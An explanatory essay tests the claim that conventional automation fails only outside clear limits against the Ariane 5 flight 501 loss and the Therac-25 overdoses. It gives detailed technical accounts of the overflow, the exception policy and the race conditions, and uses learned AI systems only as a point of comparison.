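# Software failures under ordinary operating conditions: Ariane 5, Therac-25 and later cases, compared with failures of learned systems

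## The claim that engineered automation fails only at clear limits

Software sometimes fails under ordinary operating conditions, doing the wrong thing while its operators have good reason to think they are using it normally. Engineers have studied such failures for as long as computers have controlled dangerous machines. Well-known examples are the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, and the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. These cases matter to safety engineering, and lately they have also become relevant to comparing engineered software with learned systems.

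Specified software follows explicit instructions that people wrote to meet stated requirements. Examples include the program in a washing machine and most of the software in an airliner. A learned model, such as a chatbot or an image classifier, is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, without anyone writing out its rules. On a simple view, engineered automation, meaning machinery that runs on specified software, fails only when somebody pushes it past clear limits, whereas learned models fail unpredictably on ordinary inputs. If this is right, the owner of a conventional system can avoid failures by staying within its limits, but the owner of a learned model cannot.

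The first half contains three assertions, and evidence can count against one of them while leaving the others alone:

1. Failures occur only outside the declared operating domain, which is the set of conditions that a system's documents say it is for.
2. People know in advance where the boundary of that domain lies.
3. Operators can tell when the system has crossed the boundary.

The claim should be tested against the operating limits documented before the failure. After an accident, somebody can always find the condition that triggered it and declare that condition outside the limits, which would make the claim true by definition. The claim is universal, so a single well-documented failure within those prior limits refutes it. Single cases cannot show how often such failures happen, which matters for weaker claims, such as that conventional software *rarely* fails within its limits.

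### The terms, with a lift as the example

The manual for a lift controller in a twelve-storey office building might give the number of floors, a maximum load of 630 kg and a temperature range of 5 to 40 °C. These specifications are the controller's declared operating domain. Its apparent operating domain is the range of conditions that operators and owners reasonably think it handles. The building manager has probably never opened the manual, but she believes that the lift copes with any normal working day, including nine o'clock on a Monday. People who build autonomous vehicles and similar systems use the term "operational design domain". For a learned model, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines this as the part of the model's requirements that describes its possible inputs.

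Now suppose that a defect in the controller's program makes the car set off with its doors ajar if somebody presses the door-open button in the same hundredth of a second in which the doors finish closing. The defect is the fault, the button press at that instant is the trigger, and the car moving with open doors is the failure. Until somebody presses the button at that instant, the fault is latent, meaning that it is present in the software but does no harm. It is also a race condition, because its effect depends on the relative timing of the button press and the closing of the doors.

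How often the failure happens depends on the fault and on the building. The failure region of a fault is the set of inputs and internal states on which it produces a failure. The operational profile is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in actual use. If F is the failure region and p(x) is the share of journeys on which condition x occurs, then the chance of failure on any one journey is

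P(failure) = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F.

If the unlucky press happens once in a million journeys, a lift that makes 500 journeys a day will run for about five and a half years, on average, before the fault shows. Across ten thousand such lifts, the fault will show five times a day. The same program might fail far sooner in a hospital, where porters hold the doors for beds all day. A clean record in one building is therefore weak evidence that the program will be reliable in another.

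Someone also has to recognise the wrong behaviour, which requires an oracle, a means of deciding whether a given output is correct. Any passenger can serve as the oracle when a lift moves with its doors open, but nobody in the building can tell whether the controller is right when it reports that the car weighs 540 kg.

### Who holds the claim

The three assertions are hard to find together in print. Similar claims are common, but they mostly appear in passing, in tables and introductions that are mainly about AI.

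Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often use tables to contrast conventional automation with AI. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) describes the outcomes of automation as "Deterministic" and those of AI as "Non-deterministic, unexpected". *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) repeats the point and adds that autonomous systems can handle some unexpected situations, which automation, with its fixed rules, cannot. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists elevators and washing machines as conventional automation and describes their output as "Deterministic and predictable".

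Xu's phrase conflates determinism with predictability. A program is deterministic if the same input in the same state always yields the same output. It is predictable if somebody can say beforehand what the output will be. A controller can make the same mistake every time a trigger occurs, even though nobody foresaw the first one. Determinism also does not distinguish engineered programs from learned ones. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* points out that a trained model that no longer learns in use always gives the same response to an identical input. Xu also says that learned systems perform well within the scope of their programming or training data and may perform poorly when the data change. On that account, both kinds of system work inside a domain and falter outside it, so the difference must be how well people know the domain.

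*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on security products, has the wording closest to the claim. It describes automation in robotics as "deterministic" and "predictable", states that it "operates within strict boundaries", and places its spectacular failures in scenarios "outside their programming". This wording does not include the word "only", however, and "outside their programming" is looser than "outside the declared domain", because the manual may cover a situation that the programmers overlooked.

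Safety engineers make a related but more careful claim about what a machine should do at the boundary. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes the classical approach as fail-stop, meaning that the system halts when it meets conditions outside its validated envelope, the range over which engineers have checked it. For example, a lift brakes when its speed sensor reads too high. To detect the boundary, engineers use safety monitors, separate mechanisms that watch the system and its surroundings for breaches of fixed rules. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), monitors work well when sensors can measure the relevant states and when specialists can identify the hazards and formalise them. A hazard that nobody thought of does not meet the second condition, whatever kind of program is running.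 For autonomous systems, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) acknowledges that a warning at the edge of the domain may be hard to provide because the edge itself is hard to detect.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as AI agents, which are learned models that carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools. They contrast agents with systems in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, where certification requires systems to behave consistently, limit the severity of failures and "degrade predictably under stress". They also consider a system that fails in expected ways preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. These are regulators' requirements, and whether certified systems meet them is a separate factual question. The requirements also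 leave room for failure, since the American aviation target that Rabanser and colleagues cite is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The best argument for trusting the boundary appears in a US National Academies report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Engineers in many industries write a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards will keep the system safe in its expected environments. The argument succeeds only if the real environment resembles the one they considered during design, so they have to define that environment. For a learned model, the coverage of the training data plays a similar role, but according to the report, coverage is hard to define. Images and sensor readings have so many dimensions that every input lies far from every other, and many projects use data collected for another purpose. This contrast is more solid than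 the one in the human-factors tables, because people can write down the intended domain of specified software but often can't do so for a learned model. Writing down the domain doesn't guarantee that the software works everywhere inside it.

Other writers reject all or much of the claim. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, accepts that systems have boundaries but denies that people know where they are. He defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Those boundaries can be "crisp or blurred" and "well-modeled or misunderstood". They also shift, and the people responsible tend to be overconfident about where they are. His account is broader than software, and his examples include hospitals as well as machines. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes conventional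 automation as complex, opaque and prone to "automation surprise" in conditions that operators rarely meet. She cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. In her view an accurate mental model of AI is "even more difficult" to form, which makes the difference a matter of degree. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that seemingly magical misbehaviour in traditional hardware and software is nothing new, and that operating systems, databases and distributed systems have long surprised the people who built them.

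Some of the strongest statements that AI and conventional automation fail differently concern only AI. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 385 real faults that failures of AI agents "differ fundamentally" from those of traditional software. It attributes the difference to agents having to configure a language model, keep long-lived state and call outside tools in changing environments, but plenty of conventional software does the last two. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) warns that AI can act in unexpected ways, but makes no claim about how conventional automation fails. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is more measured, listing risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software, including greater difficulty in predicting how large pre-trained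 models will fail.

The version of the claim worth testing is weaker and more plausible, and it is close to what safety engineers believe. In this version, engineered automation whose makers follow the practice of safety-critical industries behaves predictably within limits they have defined, and it stops or degrades predictably when it exceeds them. This still depends on someone having set the limits correctly, and on the machine or its operators detecting when it has exceeded them.

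### Random failures, design failures and spare units

Taken literally, the claim is false for hardware. A relay in a lift can burn out on a mild day with only two people in the car. Engineers call this a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can measure the failure rate across many parts. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. They can look random because the conditions that trigger them occur at irregular times.

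The distinction matters because the standard protection against failure, a spare unit, works only against the random sort. Suppose the lift has two identical controllers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning out in a given month. If the burnouts are independent, the chance of losing both in the same month is 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that the program in both controllers contains the door fault, and that its trigger also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a month. Both controllers receive the same button press at the same instant and both make the same mistake. The spare has bought nothing. With p for the chance that one unit burns out and q for the chance that the trigger occurs, n identical units all fail with a probability of about

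pⁿ + q.

Adding units drives the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which redundant units fail together because they share a defect. A spare protects against a design fault only if its own design doesn't have the same fault. This is partly why safety standards require more than duplication. The National Academies note that a higher safety integrity level, the grade that such standards assign to a critical function, typically brings stricter design constraints and more rigorous testing as well as more redundancy.

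### Three ways to fail inside the domain

"Automation failure" is a loose term, and writers have classified such failures in several ways. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), for example, separates failures of components, failures of whole systems and breakdowns between machines and their users. A useful way to test the claim is to look at the three main ways a system can fail while its owners are using it as they should.

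In a coding fault, a program violates its own specification under the declared operating conditions. For example, a lift's specification forbids the car to move with its doors open, but the program moves it anyway, even though the load, the temperature and the number of floors are all as the manual requires. This refutes the claim that failures occur only outside the declared conditions, even if everyone knows exactly where the limits are, because the lift was operating well within them.

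A hidden limit is a less clear-cut case, in which normal use of the whole system exceeds an unstated limit of one component. Suppose that engineers first wrote the controller for a six-storey building and gave it a list with room for 16 waiting calls, exactly enough for the six buttons in the car and the five "up" and five "down" buttons on the landings. The firm later installs the same program in the twelve-storey building, where as many as 34 calls can be waiting. When a seventeenth call arrives on a busy morning, the program writes it over the record of which floor the car has reached. A defender of the claim can reply that the list was used outside its own domain, so the failure still happened only past a limit. But the defender must then give up the assertion that people know the limit in advance, because the manager's manual said twelve floors.

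When a specification is faulty, the program does what people wrote, but what they wrote is wrong for the situation. Suppose a lift is required to go to the ground floor and open its doors when the fire alarm sounds, and the fire is on the ground floor. The software has not failed in the narrow sense, because it did what was specified, but it has put the passengers in danger. If the documents present the lift as safe in a fire, the claim is wrong because the system failed inside its declared domain. If the documents don't address where the fire might be, the claim is wrong because nobody had drawn the boundary at that point, so people did not know it in advance. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm of roughly this sort. The National Academies contrast IEC 61508, which deals with faults and failures, with ISO 21448, which deals with systems that operate as intended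 but meet situations beyond their capabilities.

Operators' ability to notice a failure depends less on the type of fault than on what the failure looks like. Anyone can see that a lift is stuck between floors, but a load sensor that reads 90 kg too low gives a believable number every time, and the overloaded car sets off as usual. Any failure with plausible output counts against the claim that operators notice when a system crosses its limits, unless they have an independent way to check the output. Faulty specifications are especially hard to catch because a check that engineers derive from the specification will agree with the program.

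## Ariane 5 flight 501 (1996): reused code on a new flight path

The best-known example of a hidden limit is the loss of the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, on 4 June 1996. After taking off from Kourou, French Guiana, it flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved, broke up and exploded. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion francs (370 million dollars) and a year's delay. The European Space Agency (ESA) and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an independent Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), appeared within seven weeks of the accident.

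Searchers recovered both guidance units from the swamp and savanna around the launch site, and investigators read out their memories, so the technical causes are well established. Later debate has been about which of the many decisions behind the failure was the mistake.

### From lift-off to break-up

Ariane 5 steers by swivelling its engine nozzles. An inertial reference system, which contains laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer, calculates the launcher's movements and its attitude, the direction it points. It sends these figures to the main flight computer, which commands the nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running as a standby. Both were practically the same as the unit already flying on Ariane 4.

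Before launch, an inertial unit has to align itself, using gravity to find the vertical and the Earth's rotation to find north. This works only while the launcher stands still at a known position. Once the launcher moves, the alignment software treats the movement as sensor error and its results become meaningless. On Ariane 5, the alignment function still ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

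One of its results was the horizontal bias, a number that indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity sensed by the unit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so its horizontal bias climbed far higher. The software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

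The Board's public report omits the value that caused the overflow, but Garlington, who worked on flight-control software for Lockheed Martin, illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). Airborne programs often scale a quantity so that its largest expected value maps to the largest available integer. If engineers expect the bias to stay between −25 and 25, each unit of bias becomes about 1,311 integer steps. A peak bias of 20 on Ariane 4 would be stored as 26,214, which fits. A bias of 26 would need 34,078, which exceeds the 16-bit maximum of 32,767. Some processors would keep the lowest 16 bits and continue with −31,458. The processor in the inertial unit instead raised an exception, an internal signal that an operation has failed.

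The programmers had not protected this conversion against such an exception, so the unit's general rule applied and its computer shut down. The standby unit failed first, 36.7 seconds after the ignition command for the main engine and about 30 seconds after lift-off. The active unit, which was running the same program and measuring the same motion, failed about 0.05 seconds later.

The flight computer could not switch to the standby unit because it had already stopped. The active unit was transmitting a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer processed as attitude data. To correct a deviation that had not occurred, the flight computer swung the booster nozzles and then the main engine's nozzle to their extreme positions. The launcher turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct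 system as designed.

The break-up began 39 seconds after the ignition command, just over two seconds after the first shutdown. The alignment function would have stopped about eight seconds later.

### Why the code was running, and why it had no protection

The alignment function kept running after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before the ignition command, and five seconds before it the launcher began operations that took hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two moments, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore let the alignment continue for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

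Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and doesn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board took this to mean that people saw no need to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That caution is reasonable in itself, because any change to a working program can introduce a fault. But Le Lann argued that bug-free software is of little use if it doesn't implement what the new system needs.

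The project deliberately left the conversion unprotected to save processor time, because it had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. Engineers examined every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of causing an overflow on conversion. They protected four but not the other three, which included the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep those values in range. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. The source code contained no direct reference to the justification, and the volume of project documents obscured the assumption from outside reviewers.

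Sources disagree on whether this reasoning was wrong or merely out of date. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, wrote that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 but no longer held when the trajectory changed. The Board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the designers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. The designers were right that the variable would stay within its limit on Ariane 4, whose path kept it there with an adequate margin, but nobody seems to have used that path to reach this conclusion.

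The partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the inertial unit, so nothing in the specification showed the supplier that the safety margin had gone. The Board did not explain why they left it out. Garlington inferred that they had assumed the two rockets' flight profiles were not significantly different.

### Why the tests missed the fault

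The supplier tested the unit rigorously against environmental conditions, beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5, but never ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. No test bench can reproduce a launcher's acceleration in all three axes, but engineers could have fed in simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable moved the gyroscopes. According to Lions, such a test would have exposed the failure. The supplier didn't perform it mainly because the unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory.

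The project had another good opportunity to find the fault at its simulation facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop tests of the complete flight. In these tests, the flight computer's commands steer a simulated launcher, whose motion feeds back into the computer. The engineers tried the planned trajectory, degraded trajectories and equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but software models replaced the two inertial units. Such a model can give the flight computer correct attitude data without containing the alignment code that overflowed.

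The project had originally meant to include the real units and inject artificial signals into them. It reversed that decision in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from the supplier's own tests.
- The electronics that generated the test signals were not precise enough to check the navigation software, which depends on very accurate measurements.
- Engineers could simulate failures of the unit only with a model, not with real equipment.
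- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection and could reduce precision further.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought a system test should also check that the parts work together in the new application. It thought the project could have accepted less precision and established the accuracy of the guidance by other means. It also saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. Similar confidence in inherited code features in the Therac-25 accidents. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software in a simulation with the actual trajectory of flight 501, and the same failure occurred.

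### Shutdown on exception as a design choice

The overflow led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure to the other computers, saving the details in permanent memory, and stopping the processor. The Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Restarting the unit in flight wouldn't have helped, because it could not easily recalculate its attitude after a shutdown.

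The rule makes sense for random hardware failures. If a component in one unit breaks, the unit's output may be nonsense, and it is safer to shut that unit down and use the working spare. The Board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures. But the flight path caused the overflow in both units, so the rule shut down two units whose hardware still worked. This common-cause failure was close to certain on Ariane 5's trajectory.

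Flight 501 shows a problem with the weaker claim that well-engineered automation stops predictably when it exceeds its limits. The inertial units did stop predictably, detecting the overflow and responding as specified, but a launcher cannot safely fly without guidance. Stopping works for a lift because a stationary lift is usually safe.

The Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, and that designers should confine exceptions to the task in which they occur wherever possible. Had the unit stopped only the alignment task, which no longer had any purpose, it could probably have kept calculating attitude. However, under this approach a unit with a real hardware fault might keep sending plausible but wrong figures. Garlington noted that the Board had not specified how the unit should calculate its best estimates. In *Ariane 501* (1996), its summary of the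 report, ESA promised to switch off alignment after lift-off, remove the processor shutdown and run real trajectories on the units' electronics.

### Inside or outside the limits?

Flight 501 offers a good case for the claim that engineered automation fails only at clear limits. The inertial unit worked on Ariane 4, and the Board found that Ariane 4's path could not have produced the overflow. Ariane 5 then took the unit outside the range for which its designers had justified it. Programmers know how large a 16-bit integer can be, and the engineers had listed this conversion as one of seven risks. The launch was also Ariane 5's first, so it was partly a test, and it revealed a limit that earlier tests had missed.

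The flight was normal until the inertial reference units failed. The weather was acceptable, propulsion was within specification, and the high horizontal velocity was part of the planned trajectory. Anyone judging by the launcher's documents would have placed this flight inside its declared operating domain.

The Board found that the inertial unit's specification did not indicate the operational restrictions that resulted from the supplier's implementation, and it thought that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that an obscure part of a document did state that the horizontal bias had to fit in 16 bits. Garlington doubted this, noting that the Board was discussing the reasons for leaving the conversion unprotected and that its wording left open whether any document stated them clearly.

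Under the rule that only limits documented before the failure count, "for use on Ariane 4 trajectories only" is a restriction added in hindsight. The claim that failures happen only outside the declared domain is false for the launcher, and true for the inertial unit only if someone adds the missing declaration afterwards. The claim that people know the boundary in advance is false for both. The engineers knew that the maximum was 32,767, but not that the planned flight would exceed it.

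The accident is weaker evidence that conventional software is *unpredictable*. The failure would have happened on every launch along that trajectory, so a single realistic simulation would have revealed it. One simulation might not reveal a fault that depends on rare timing.

### Software error or system error

The Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial unit, and added that the reviews and tests were inadequate to detect them. Le Lann, of the French research institute INRIA, replied in December 1996 that the software engineers had made no errors that contributed to the failure. He attributed it to faults in system engineering, the work of turning the needs of the whole rocket into complete specifications for its parts.

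His main argument is that somebody with knowledge of the flight had to supply the range of the horizontal bias, because it depends on the launcher's velocity. A programmer can set the range of a counter that exists only inside the program. If engineers had built the conversion into a hardware chip with the same limited storage, he argued, the rocket would have failed in the same way, and the Board would have blamed a hardware design error, a diagnosis he thought equally meaningless. He also argued that proving that every module met its specification would not have prevented the accident, because the specifications were incomplete.

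Le Lann was right that the code met the specification it was given, and the Board agreed that the supplier had followed its instructions on shutdown. In the terms used for the lift, flight 501 failed because of a hidden limit in the conversion and a faulty specification for handling exceptions, not a coding fault.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about labels, since the Board also criticised the missing trajectory data, the system tests and the exception policy. Le Lann unfairly wrote that the Board had ignored the weakness of identical backup units, because Lions explicitly warned that losing a software function was hazardous when both units ran the same software.

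His remedy was a proof-based method in which engineers must list every variable connected to the outside world, state its range and prove that the design can handle it. The method would have forced someone to ask how large the horizontal bias could become on Ariane 5. To answer, they would still have needed the right flight data, which the partners had chosen to exclude from the unit's specification.

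He also proposed that designers use spares of different designs when they cannot prove that there are no common faults, although experiments show that independently written programs can share faults too.

### Would a written contract have prevented it?

Jézéquel and Meyer called the accident a "reuse specification error". They recommended design by contract, a method in which each routine has a precondition that the calling code must satisfy and a postcondition that the routine guarantees in return. Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has built-in support for these contracts. For the fatal conversion, they proposed a precondition limiting the horizontal bias to a stated maximum. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, mostly because reviewers would have checked whether each call satisfied it. They conceded that the project would probably have switched off run-time checks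 of preconditions in flight to save processor time.

Garlington replied that this only moves the problem. His first draft, from July 1997, listed what a review would have needed to succeed. Programmers would have had to write the right precondition, even though the team thought an overflow improbable. Reviewers with the right expertise would have had to read the code itself and pick out this condition from many others. They would also have needed the Ariane 5 flight profile, which the specification left out. The same omission would have kept checks during testing from catching the error, because the Ariane 4 flight data would not have violated the precondition.

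Garlington also found mistakes in Jézéquel and Meyer's published example. Their routine takes an integer as its input, but the real failure occurred during the conversion of a floating-point number to an integer, so the overflow would have happened before the check. Their precondition also has no lower bound, so it would accept a negative number too large in magnitude to fit. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they support his point that programmers can get contracts wrong. He preferred a realistic test of the integrated system, which would have caught the fault in the code as written.

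His case against "probably" is convincing. The computer scientist Robert Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, similarly objected that a disaster of this kind is a chain of events and that breaking any link would have prevented it. Jézéquel, who published Dewar's comments on his web page, accepted that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but he maintained the narrower point that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing the component in a new context.

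That point holds despite Garlington's criticism, and it is close to the Board's complaint that nobody had declared the unit's restrictions. It also matters where they are declared. When Meyer and Gillon (2000) debated the case on Usenet, an early internet discussion system, Gillon objected that the Ariane project had reused a whole replaceable unit rather than a software module. A precondition inside the code might never have reached the people who chose the unit for Ariane 5. They would have needed to find the limit in the unit's specification.

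## Therac-25 (1985–1987): overdoses triggered by ordinary typing

Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiotherapy machines severely overdosed six patients. Unlike the inertial units on Ariane 5, which did what their specification required, the Therac-25 malfunctioned, delivering a beam about a hundred times too strong while the operator's screen showed the correct treatment.

The Therac-25 accidents did not lead to a public inquiry like the one after flight 501. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner had to infer much about how the manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), developed its software.

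### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerates electrons into a narrow beam. Doctors treat shallow tumours with the electrons themselves and deeper ones with X-rays, which the machine makes by firing the electrons at a target.

In electron mode, the beam has an energy of 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV), and scanning magnets spread it over the treatment area, because the raw beam is dangerous to living tissue. In X-ray mode, the energy is always 25 MeV. A cone-shaped flattener evens out the X-rays but absorbs most of them, so the machine needs a beam current about 100 times greater than in electron mode.

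A turntable carries the equipment for both modes and has three positions:

- In the electron position, it holds the scanning magnets and an ion chamber, which measures the dose.
- In the X-ray position, it holds the target, the flattener and another ion chamber.
- In the field-light position, it holds a mirror and a lamp that show staff where the beam will fall. It has no ion chamber, because the beam should never be on.

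The main hazard was the beam running at X-ray current while the turntable was not in the X-ray position. Accelerators traditionally had electromechanical interlocks that blocked the beam unless the turntable was in the right place. AECL replaced many of these with software checks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code for an earlier machine, the Therac-6. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada.

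### The six accidents

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rad (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rad to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it, although a small area of the body can tolerate more.

| Date and place | Estimated dose | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rad | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
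| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rad | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer in November | Unproven, possibly the counter fault |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Lower than at Yakima in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability | Unproven |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rad | Died five months later | Data-entry fault |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rad, from a re-creation | Died three weeks later | Data-entry fault |
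| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rad | Died in April; already terminally ill | Counter fault |

The journalist Rose (1994), in *Fatal Dose*, attributes the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents to the counter fault. Leveson and Turner consider the cause proven only for the last of the three. Some evidence suggests that the fault may also have caused the other two. At Hamilton, the console showed no dose while the patient was burned, which would fit a turntable in the field-light position. The first Yakima patient had the same striped burn as the second. But nobody reproduced either accident.

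The first Tyler accident is much better understood. The East Texas Cancer Center had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years. On 21 March 1986, a man came for his ninth treatment after surgeons had removed a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rad of 22 MeV electrons.

The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the settings were "verified" and the beam was ready, so she pressed "B" to turn it on.

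The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. A sheet on the machine explained the code only as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 requested. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause, and the same message appeared.

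The patient was alone in a shielded room. That day the intercom was broken and the video display was unplugged. After the first attempt, he felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the beam from the second attempt hit his arm. He then pounded on the door until the operator opened it. A doctor suspected an electric shock and sent him home. The hospital physicist found the machine's calibration normal, and staff treated other patients with it for the rest of the day.

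Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rad in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. The display had shown an underdose because the intense beam saturated the ion chamber, which then read far too low.

### Why the machine missed the correction

The program ran several tasks concurrently, and a scheduler started them every tenth of a second. They exchanged information through shared variables, with nothing to prevent one task from changing a value while another was still relying on it. Four parts of the program were involved:

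- The keyboard handler stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable called MEOS. When the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, it also set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
- A task called Hand read one byte of MEOS and turned the turntable to match.
- A routine called Datent read the other byte and loaded the corresponding beam settings from a table.
- Datent then called a routine named Magnet, which took about 8 seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam.

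During those 8 seconds, Magnet repeatedly called a delay routine, Ptime, which was supposed to exit if the operator changed the mode or energy, so that Datent could start again. But Ptime checked for edits only while a separate flag showed that the magnets were being set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. Later runs therefore did not detect edits.

When Magnet finished, Datent checked the completion flag. If it was set, the program moved on to its next phase, Set-Up Test, and did not run Datent again. The turntable had followed the correction but the beam settings had not, and Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that compared the two.

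The table shows how the same correction can fail or succeed. The 8-second delay is real, but the other times are illustrative.

| Time | Quick operator: failure | Slow operator: no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Types "x"; Datent loads X-ray settings and calls Magnet | Does the same |
| 3 s | Reaches the command line, which sets the completion flag | Is still filling in other fields |
| 5 s | Changes "x" to "e"; Hand moves the turntable to the electron position | Is still filling in other fields |
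| 7 s | Returns to the command line | Is still filling in other fields |
| 8 s | Magnet finishes; Datent finds the flag set and moves on with X-ray settings | Magnet finishes; Datent finds the flag unset and starts again |
| 10 s | Presses "B"; an X-ray-strength beam passes through the electron position | Changes "x" to "e"; Hand moves the turntable |
| 16 s | | Datent starts again, reads "e" and loads electron settings |
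| 20 s | | Reaches the command line, which sets the flag |
| 24 s | | Datent finds the flag set and moves on with electron settings |

The beam settings were correct only if Datent read MEOS after the last change. AECL later repaired Ptime's error by clearing its flag only after all the magnets had been set. The completion flag still showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, so AECL added a variable to show when the operator had moved the cursor off that line.

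Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so before installing the first machine, AECL let them copy existing values by pressing return.

### How the physicist found the trigger

Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April.

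Four days later, the same operator treated a man for skin cancer on his face. She made the same correction, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, so she heard him moaning and ran in. He died on 1 May.

Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist, took the machine out of service immediately. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and according to Rose, the two of them retyped the prescription for hours until the message appeared. They found that it depended on how fast the operator corrected the entry. Hager practised until he could produce the failure at will. He first measured a dose of about 804 rad, but the ion chamber was saturated. After adjusting his method, he found that the dose exceeded 4,000 rad.

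An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the failure. Hager explained that the data had to be typed quickly. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rad.

### A counter that returned to zero

AECL was still working on its corrections when the Therac-25 overdosed the second Yakima patient on 17 January 1987. He should have received 86 rad in total, including two small exposures to check his position. The operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment, then used the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. The beam came on with the turntable still in the field-light position.

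Leveson and Turner trace this to another race condition, in the phase after data entry. While the machine waited for setup to finish, Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass it added one to a shared variable, Class3. A separate housekeeping task read Class3 and used it as follows:

1. If Class3 was not zero, the task checked the position of the turntable. If the position was wrong, it recorded a fault in another shared variable, F$mal.
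2. If Class3 was zero, the task skipped the check.
3. Set-Up Test read F$mal. If F$mal was zero, treatment could proceed.

Class3 occupied one byte, so it could hold only values from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 returned it to zero. On every 256th pass, the program therefore skipped the position check, although the turntable had not moved. The accident happened when the operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes. The machine fired the full 25 MeV beam without the target or scanning, and the mirror scattered it over the patient's chest.

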